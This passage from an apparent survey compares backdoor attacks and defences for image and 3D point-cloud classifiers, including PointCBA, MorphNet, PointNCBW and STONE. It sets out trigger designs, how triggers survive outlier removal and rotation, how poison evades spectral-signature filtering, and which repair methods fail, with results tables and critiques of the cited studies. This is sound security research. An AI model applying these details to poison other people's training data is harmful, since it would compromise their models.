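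More classes also give more chances for a false alarm. Suppose the defender accepts a 5% chance of flagging a clean model and treats the classes as independent. To be flagged, a class must then look more extreme than about 99.5% of normal classes when there are 10 classes, and about 99.95% when there are 100. But having more classes also helps the defender by providing more normal classes for comparison.

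Yang and colleagues tested two per-class methods, and neither found their checkerboard trigger. BTI-DBF, which tries to recover the trigger, produced patterns that did not point to any particular class on CIFAR-10 or IN-100. MM-BD checks whether the model's outputs can be unusually biased toward one class. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96. MM-BD gave a p-value of 0.99 on both datasets.

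Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, attribute such failures partly to natural features. The target class's score reflects both its natural features and the trigger, while the other classes' scores reflect only their natural features. A clean class that is very easy to recognise can therefore score as high as the target. They propose removing each class's natural features from the search.

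Searching only at right angles to each class's natural features could help a detector find the target class. Suppose the detector finds the largest score that an input of length 1 can produce for each class, and flags the class with the highest. A clean class has natural features of strength 5, while the target class has natural features of strength 3 and a trigger of strength 2, at right angles to them. The clean class scores 5 and the target √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, so the detector flags the wrong class. If it searches only at right angles to each class's natural features, the clean class scores 0 and the target 2.

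In a real network, natural features can fill so much of the space that forbidding any overlap with them would leave nothing to search. Yang, Miller and Kesidis therefore penalise overlap instead. They report that this improved several detectors on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), GTSRB (43) and Tiny-ImageNet (200). The defender needs a few clean images from every class, and the search still runs once per class.

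Their derivation assumes a dirty-label attack, in which the poison comes from a different class. The harder attack they devised to test detectors mixes correct and incorrect labels. The method should still apply to clean-label attacks whose trigger has little in common with the target class. It is less clear how well it would work when the trigger resembles the target's natural features, as in Narcissus, because suppressing those features could suppress part of the trigger too.

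### Repairing the model

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without identifying its target, which avoids repeating the work for each class. Fine-tuning continues training on trusted images to try to make the model stop responding to the trigger. Fine-pruning removes the parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images before fine-tuning, because some of those parts may respond to the trigger.

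Huo and Wolter's method, NT-ML, trains a second network on the first one's predictions but leaves out the probability of each image's labelled class. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target. The two networks then learn from each other on a small set of clean images. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, NT-ML requires control over the original training.

Huo and Wolter gave every method clean images equal in number to 5% of the training data. The clean-label attacks poisoned 80% of the target class. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

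| Dataset (K) | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NT-ML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | Label-consistent | 99.97 | 54.37 | 42.12 | 1.92 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | Narcissus | 86.48 | 14.11 | 46.34 | 8.96 |
| GTSRB (43) | Label-consistent | 61.11 | 10.89 | 8.34 | 2.27 |
| GTSRB (43) | Narcissus | 61.70 | 18.80 | 27.13 | 8.81 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | Label-consistent | 84.43 | 21.24 | 16.61 | 9.70 |
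| CIFAR-100 (100) | Narcissus | 55.81 | 5.43 | 6.93 | 7.64 |

Removing the backdoors could lower accuracy more when there were more classes, though the backdoors were not generally harder to remove. Averaged over all the attacks in the study, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.8 on CIFAR-100. This may be because the defender had about 250 clean images per class on CIFAR-10 and only 25 on CIFAR-100. But fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on GTSRB, with about 46 images per class, so the difficulty of the task must matter as well.

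The same repair method can succeed against one clean-label attack and fail against another. In Huo and Wolter's tests on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM, a variant of fine-tuning that targets unusually large weights, cut Narcissus's success rate from 86.48% to 9.21% but left the label-consistent attack at 81.37%. Yang and colleagues also gave FT-SAM 5% clean data, and the checkerboard's success rate fell only from 95.72% to 94.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.76% to 83.51% on IN-100. Huo and Wolter were testing their own defence, and Yang and colleagues their own attack, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

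A simple change to the input sometimes worked better than repairing the model. Yang and colleagues found that strong blurring reduced the checkerboard's success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to between 9.68% and 12.53% on IN-100. However, a modified version of the attack brought the rate back above 50% on both datasets.

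## What stealth costs in point clouds

In point clouds, as in images, a clean-label trigger competes with the content of the example, but it must also survive routine processing that photographs seldom go through. People who train 3D classifiers often delete stray points and rotate the shapes at random, and either step can destroy a trigger. Human inspection is less of a threat than it is with images, because point clouds are sparse and irregular, and real scans already contain noise, distorted shapes and partly hidden objects (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *PointBA*).

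### What changes without a pixel grid

Every pixel in a photograph has a fixed position, so an attacker can stamp the same pixels in every image and limit how much each colour value changes. The points in a cloud have no order. The 500th point may lie on a chair's leg in one file and on its back in another, so moving point 500 to the left in every file produces no common pattern. So the attacker has to define the trigger by position in space or by the local shape of the surface.

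Because PointNet keeps only the largest value of each feature, a few added points can change its output. But the points that matter vary between networks. In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) note that shapes altered to fool one clean network often fail to fool another, even when both have the same architecture and training data. They see this as a reason to plant a backdoor instead of relying on altering shapes at test time.

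The most common filter is statistical outlier removal. For each point x_i, it computes the average distance to the k nearest neighbours:

d_i = (1/k) Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖, summed over the k nearest neighbours x_j

The filter computes d_i, the mean distance from point i to its k nearest neighbours, and deletes points whose d_i is unusually large. Whether a small ball of added points survives depends partly on how many points it contains. Suppose k = 20 and the ball has a radius of 0.025 and sits 0.5 away from the object. If the ball contains 50 points, each has 20 neighbours within it, so d_i is at most 0.05. If it contains ten points, each has only nine neighbours in the ball and the other eleven must come from the object, so d_i is about 0.3 and the filter is likely to delete the ball.

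Random rotation keeps each training shape intact but presents it to the network in many orientations, so orientation no longer predicts the label.

### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is an inserted cluster of points. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian carrying a ball, which makes a car's classifier mistake the pedestrian for a car. They choose the cluster's position with a surrogate model and adjust its size so that its points are spaced about like the object's, which helps it escape outlier removal. The cluster's position mattered much more than its shape. Their dirty-label attack, PCBA, succeeded at least 87% of the time on a chosen source class.

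Li and colleagues tried a ball and a rotation as dirty-label triggers, in attacks that Wei and colleagues call PointPBA-Ball and PointPBA-Rotation. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack that rotated a shape by 10° about one axis succeeded at least 93% of the time on three datasets and four networks.

A limit on how far points can move is a poor measure of what people notice, as rotation shows. If the trigger rotates the shape by an angle ω, each point moves by 2 sin(ω/2) times its distance from the axis, which is 17% of that distance for 10° and 43% for 25°. A chair turned by 25° is still obviously a chair, although pixel changes that large would ruin a photograph.

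Local deformation bends parts of the shape without adding points. IRBA, one of the dirty-label attacks Wei and colleagues used for comparison, does this with a different distortion for each sample.

A spectral trigger changes the shape through its coarse and fine detail. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, divide each shape into 32 overlapping patches of neighbouring points and select the 16 where the surface curvature varies most, because people are less likely to notice changes there. They connect each point in a patch to its neighbours, which gives the patch a set of basic patterns of variation, the columns of a matrix U. Some of these patterns vary slowly across the patch and others vary sharply from point to point. If S holds the patch's coordinates and ξ is the trigger, the altered patch is

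S′ = U(UᵀS + ξ) = S + Uξ

The second form follows because UUᵀ is the identity matrix. The same ξ therefore moves points differently in each patch, depending on how its points are connected. Changing the slow patterns too much visibly bends the patch, and changing the sharp ones too much leaves stray points.

| Trigger | Visibility | Survival under preprocessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted cluster | A separate lump, easier to see if it is large or far from the shape | Outlier removal can delete small or sparse clusters, but larger, denser ones often survive |
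| Rotation | Leaves the shape intact, but can stand out if all other shapes face the same way | Random rotation about the same axis removes the signal |
| Local deformation | Can look like natural variation, or visibly bent if strong | Often survives rotation, but outlier removal can delete points the deformation scatters |
| Spectral change | Hard to see if it avoids both broad bending and stray points | Outlier removal threatens changes that leave isolated points |

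The less visible triggers usually require more from the attacker. Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the victim's training, and they give the altered shapes wrong labels. Their results don't show that a spectral trigger would work if the attacker could only supply correctly labelled data.

### How PointCBA works

PointCBA, the clean-label attack in *PointBA*, uses a ball as its trigger. The attacker also rotates shapes to prepare them for training, but doesn't rotate them at test time.

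Li and colleagues first train a clean network and randomly choose some shapes from the target class. For each chosen shape X_j, they look for the rotation that makes it least like the rest of its class to that network:

maximise Σ D(φ(X_j A_ω), φ(X_i)), summed over the other target-class shapes X_i

Here A_ω is the rotation, φ gives the network's features and D measures the distance between them. The attacker limits the rotation to 25° so that it doesn't attract attention. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which tests a few angles and chooses the next ones from the results. The attacker then replaces some of the points with a small ball near one corner of the surrounding box, and keeps the correct label.

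If the target is "toilet", the victim's network has to learn that these oddly turned toilets are toilets. The usual features of a toilet help less, and the ball appears in every one of the turned toilets. Turner and colleagues used the same remedy for images, with adversarial noise instead of rotation. The victim also trains the whole network from scratch, so it may not learn the same features that were used to choose the rotations. Hidden Trigger's attack was easier in this respect because the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network.

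Li and colleagues tested the preparation step on PointNet++ by comparing three versions of the attack.

| Preparation of the poisoned shapes | ModelNet10 | ShapeNetPart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball only | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| Ball and a random rotation | 40.2% | 41.0% |
| Ball and the calculated rotation | 53.8% | 48.6% |

The trigger is the same in every row, so the results are good evidence that competition with natural features also weakens the attack on point clouds. More than half of the improvement came from rotating the shapes at random, without any search.

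In the main experiments, half of the target class was poisoned. ModelNet10 is a ten-class subset of ModelNet40, and PointCNN is another point-cloud network. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Victim network | ModelNet10 (K = 10) | ShapeNetPart (K = 16) | ModelNet40 (K = 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 82.5 | 48.3 | 56.8 |
| PointNet++ | 53.8 | 48.6 | 66.0 |
| DGCNN | 46.8 | 66.6 | 50.9 |
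| PointCNN | 63.4 | 51.4 | 61.2 |

Averaged over the four networks, success here was about 62% with ten classes, 54% with sixteen and 59% with forty, so it didn't fall steadily as K grew. Wei and colleagues later found a clear decline, but they poisoned 1% of the data and used other target classes. The toilets in ModelNet10 also belong to ModelNet40, so half of that class is about 170 shapes, compared with the 98 or so that Wei and colleagues altered in ModelNet40. PointCBA's weakness on ModelNet40 may therefore depend heavily on the amount of poison and the choice of target.

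The size of the target class seems to matter more. Li and colleagues attacked PointNet++ using each ModelNet10 class as the target, again poisoning half of that class. The attack succeeded 23.1% of the time when the target was bathtubs, which make up 2.7% of the dataset, and 64.5% of the time when it was chairs, which make up 22.2%. Across the ten classes, the correlation between class size and success is about 0.7. The dirty-label attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time for every target class.

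Part of the correlation may come from the success rate formula, which includes test shapes that already belong to the target class. Even if chairs made up 22.2% of the test set and bathtubs 2.7%, excluding those target-class shapes would only narrow the gap from 41 points to about 33. Every case has ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain the difference, but the number of poisoned shapes can (roughly 54 bathtubs and 440 chairs). Class size doesn't explain all the variation, though, since nightstands and dressers each make up 5.0% of the data but had success rates of 59.6% and 43.5%.

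PointCBA survived common preprocessing fairly well. Random jitter and scaling during training lowered its success rate by at most five percentage points, and random rotation lowered it by less than ten. Outlier removal had little effect until k reached 20, when success fell by about eight points. Varying the ball's position did more damage, lowering success to as little as 19.9%, while the dirty-label ball was not sensitive to such shifts. That could make PointCBA hard to use with a real object, which an attacker can't place at exactly the same point every time.

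### A different deformation for every shape

Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds*, train a network, MorphNet, instead of using a fixed trigger. MorphNet takes a shape and a target class and returns a slightly deformed copy of the shape. The same network makes deformations for every class, so one round of poisoning plants a backdoor for all of them, much like FFCBA in images.

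MorphNet first turns the points into features. One branch passes these on unchanged, which preserves the overall shape. The other compresses them, adds a code for the target class, and expands the result into new features that carry the deformation. The network then combines the branches and produces new coordinates. Tian and colleagues run two such blocks in sequence and give the second the original shape again, so the result doesn't drift too far from it.

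Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The first is low when a clean PointNet assigns the deformed shape to the desired class. The second is the Chamfer distance between the original shape X and its deformed copy Y:

CD(X, Y) = Σ min ‖x − y‖² over y in Y, summed over x in X
 + Σ min ‖x − y‖² over x in X, summed over y in Y

Each point contributes its squared distance to the nearest point in the other cloud. (Some papers divide the sums by the number of points, so their figures can't be compared directly.)

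The attacker poisons 30% of each class by deforming those shapes towards their own class, so a poisoned chair becomes slightly more chair-like to the clean PointNet and keeps the label "chair". At test time, the attacker deforms any other shape towards whichever class they want.

MorphNet's average success rate over all targets was 82.4% on the 40 classes of ModelNet40 and 76.7% on the 55 classes of ShapeNetCore v2. Tian and colleagues also rebuilt the image attack of Turner and colleagues and the video attack of Zhao and colleagues with 20-point triggers. These averaged 11.7% and 18.3%, respectively, on five ModelNet40 targets. MorphNet averaged 75.5% on the same five, even though it was attacking all 40 classes at once.

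Keeping the deformation small greatly reduced the attack's success only when the Chamfer penalty was strong. Relaxing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.02 raised success from 40.6% to 82.4% and the distance from 2.12 to 3.81. Relaxing it further to 0.01 raised the distance to 6.37 but added only 0.7 percentage points of success.

Outlier removal nearly eliminated the attack. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a second version with a penalty on the 30 most isolated points in each shape. The table shows success rates before and after they applied outlier removal to the test shapes.

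| Version | Dataset | No filter | Outlier removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | ModelNet40 | 82.4% | 5.6% |
| With the penalty on isolated points | ModelNet40 | 62.8% | 17.7% |
| Standard | ShapeNetCore v2 | 76.7% | 4.8% |
| With the penalty on isolated points | ShapeNetCore v2 | 57.2% | 15.1% |

On ModelNet40, the penalty lowered the attack's success rate by almost 20 points without the filter and raised it by 12 points with the filter, but the filtered attack still failed more than four times out of five. Much of the standard version's effect evidently came from stray points. Random rotation during training did less damage than the filter but still lowered the standard version's success rate from 82.4% to 58.1%.

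The deformations were harder to find in the training data. Spectral signatures, a filter that looks for a direction shared by the poisoned examples' features, ranked the shapes in each class by suspicion. Poisoned shapes made up 38% of the more suspicious half, compared with the 30% expected in a random half. MorphNet's changes vary from shape to shape, so they give the filter less of a common signal than a fixed trigger would.

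It isn't clear how much of the 82.4% success rate comes from a learned backdoor. Tian and colleagues trained the deformations to fool a clean PointNet, then tested them on a poisoned PointNet, and their main results don't include a second clean PointNet for comparison. Success fell to 42.4% on DGCNN and 49.9% on PointNet++, which could mean that part of the effect is an ordinary adversarial perturbation suited to PointNet. But Xiang and colleagues say such perturbations transfer poorly between point-cloud networks, so poisoning may well account for much of the effect. Testing the same deformed shapes on clean versions of all three networks would show how much poisoning contributes.

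MorphNet and PointCBA are both clean-label attacks on point clouds, and both appeared three years before the paper in which Wei and colleagues call PointCBA the only existing one. The omission matters because their evidence that positive triggers fail with many classes comes from a single attack. MorphNet uses a positive trigger and worked on 40 and 55 classes, though it poisoned 30% of the data instead of 1%. Early priority claims in this field also need some care, since Xiang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues each described their 2021 work as the first backdoor attack on point clouds.

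### What PointNCBW's distance leaves out

PointNCBW uses a negative trigger, which stops a network from recognising the target class. Smaller alterations make the method less visible but also less effective. Wei and colleagues measured this trade-off on ModelNet40 with PointNet by varying the number of random orientations they tried before choosing a rotation and the penalty on moving individual points. A higher penalty means smaller shifts.

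| Orientations tried | Penalty on point shifts | Watermark success rate | Chamfer distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 17.9% | 0.004 |
| 0 | 10 | 26.2% | 0.012 |
| 15 | 50 | 58.0% | 0.004 |
| 15 | 10 | 67.5% | 0.011 |
| 30 | 50 | 82.1% | 0.004 |
| 30 | 10 | 86.2% | 0.012 |

They conclude that larger perturbations make the watermark more effective. Success rises from 17.9% in the top row of the table to 86.2% in the bottom row, while the distance triples. But the distance explains little of that rise, because with the penalty at 50, success goes from 17.9% to 82.1% while the distance stays at 0.004.

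Wei and colleagues measure the Chamfer distance between the rotated shape and the same shape after its points are shifted, so the distance excludes the rotation, which accounts for most of the attack's success. With 30 orientations, allowing three times the distance raised the success rate by only 4.1 percentage points.

Wei and colleagues' method draws the starting orientations from the full range of angles, with no equivalent of PointCBA's 25° limit, so it could turn a chair upside down. The label "chair" would still be correct, so the sample would pass a label check. But in a dataset such as ModelNet40, where the objects are already aligned, it could stand out to anyone who compares orientations. Wei and colleagues consider the rotations inconspicuous. They acknowledge that extremely detailed inspection might reveal the watermark, but argue that inspecting a large dataset that closely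 is impractical.

The ball's radius and number of points affected the success rate much less. Doubling the radius from 0.025 to 0.05 raised the rate from 82.1% to 85.1%, and cutting the ball from 50 points to 20 lowered it only to 80.4%. An owner who wants a less visible watermark could therefore start by shrinking the ball.

### Trying to remove the watermark

Wei and colleagues then tried to remove the watermark in five ways.

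| Removal method | Clean accuracy | Watermark success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| Random rotation during training | 88.2% | 78.2% |
| Random noise during training | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier removal | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 20% of the clean data | 88.8% | 81.5% |
| Adaptive removal | 88.5% | 75.6% |

Outlier removal had almost no effect on PointNCBW's success rate. The filter compared each point with its 20 nearest neighbours (k = 20), and the trigger is a cluster of 50 points, so each has enough close neighbours to avoid removal. MorphNet had no such cluster, and the same kind of filter eliminated almost all of its success. The two success rates aren't directly comparable, however, because PointNCBW counts any wrong answer as a success.

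In the adaptive test, the person training the network knows how PointNCBW works but not its target or trigger. Every ten passes through the data, they rotate each training shape to the orientation that changes its features most, to try to undo the similarity to the target class that the watermark depends on. This is the most effective method, but it lowers success by only 6.5 points.

The result for random rotation is more surprising, because the augmentation turned shapes by up to 180° in either direction about each axis, which should replace the carefully chosen orientations with arbitrary ones. One possible explanation is that random orientations also leave some marked shapes looking like the target class, just as random rotation accounted for much of the effect in PointCBA. Another is that each shape may have been rotated only once instead of on every pass, which Wei and colleagues don't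 specify. The network would then be less likely to learn to ignore orientation.

Wei and colleagues admit that PointNCBW depends on networks being sensitive to rotation. Without trying different orientations, it succeeded only 18% to 26% of the time. They didn't test a rotation-invariant network, which gives the same answer whichever way a shape is turned. The rotation step would do nothing for such a network, and PointCBA's preparation would fail for the same reason.

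### Several targets with one kind of trigger

By late 2025, dirty-label attacks could let an attacker choose among several target classes just by placing balls in different positions. *STONE* (Shan, Lian and Wang, 2025) assigns each target class its own position, so a ball in one corner of the box makes the model predict "girl" and an identical ball in the opposite corner makes it predict "table". With four targets and 1% of ModelNet40 poisoned in total, the attack succeeded 94.4% of the time on PointNet. Using two balls for each target raised this to 99.4%.

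The positions have to be far enough apart for the network to distinguish them. Shan and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model of training to argue that a trigger's effect fades rapidly with distance from its trained position. In a test on ModelNet10, where the box had sides of length 1, the success rate fell to about 5% once the ball was roughly 0.26 from that position. A grid with that spacing would have room for 64 balls, but they tested at most four targets, so it isn't known whether the method would work for all forty classes of ModelNet40.

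Their tests on ShapeNetPart also show how few points a trigger needs. Each ball contains 1% of the points, or about ten if the shapes have 1,024 points. When a filter deleted the eight most isolated points from each shape, the single-ball attack still succeeded almost every time, so two surviving points were apparently enough. When it deleted ten, success fell to between 15% and 24%. Two balls per target kept success above 99% in both cases, but they add twice as many points and are easier to see.

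All of these results rely on wrong labels. Shan and colleagues say that a clean-label attack with several targets and no restriction on the source class "remains unrealized" for point clouds. They describe PointCBA as too weak to be practical and cite a 2025 successor, PointCBA-S, which succeeds more often but works only for particular source classes.

MorphNet seems to contradict the claim, because it keeps labels correct, accepts any source shape and can target any class. Shan and colleagues mean only attacks that vary a simple trigger and assume no access to the victim's model. MorphNet makes its deformations with a trained network, but the attacker can train that network using their own PointNet, and the attack still succeeded 42% to 50% of the time against other architectures. A more accurate claim would be that nobody had shown a strong clean-label attack of this kind that also survives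 outlier removal.

STONE's balls would probably be difficult to use in a clean-label attack, because the attacker could add each ball only to shapes from its own target class, where it would compete with the shapes' natural features.

In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network that rebuilds shapes, rather than classifying them, to turn any marked shape into one the attacker chose. They found that the network often rebuilt the original shape instead, because the marked input still contained the original geometry. The more they deformed the input, the closer the output came to the attacker's shape. The original shape can therefore weaken the trigger's effect even when the task has no class labels and the attacker controls the training.
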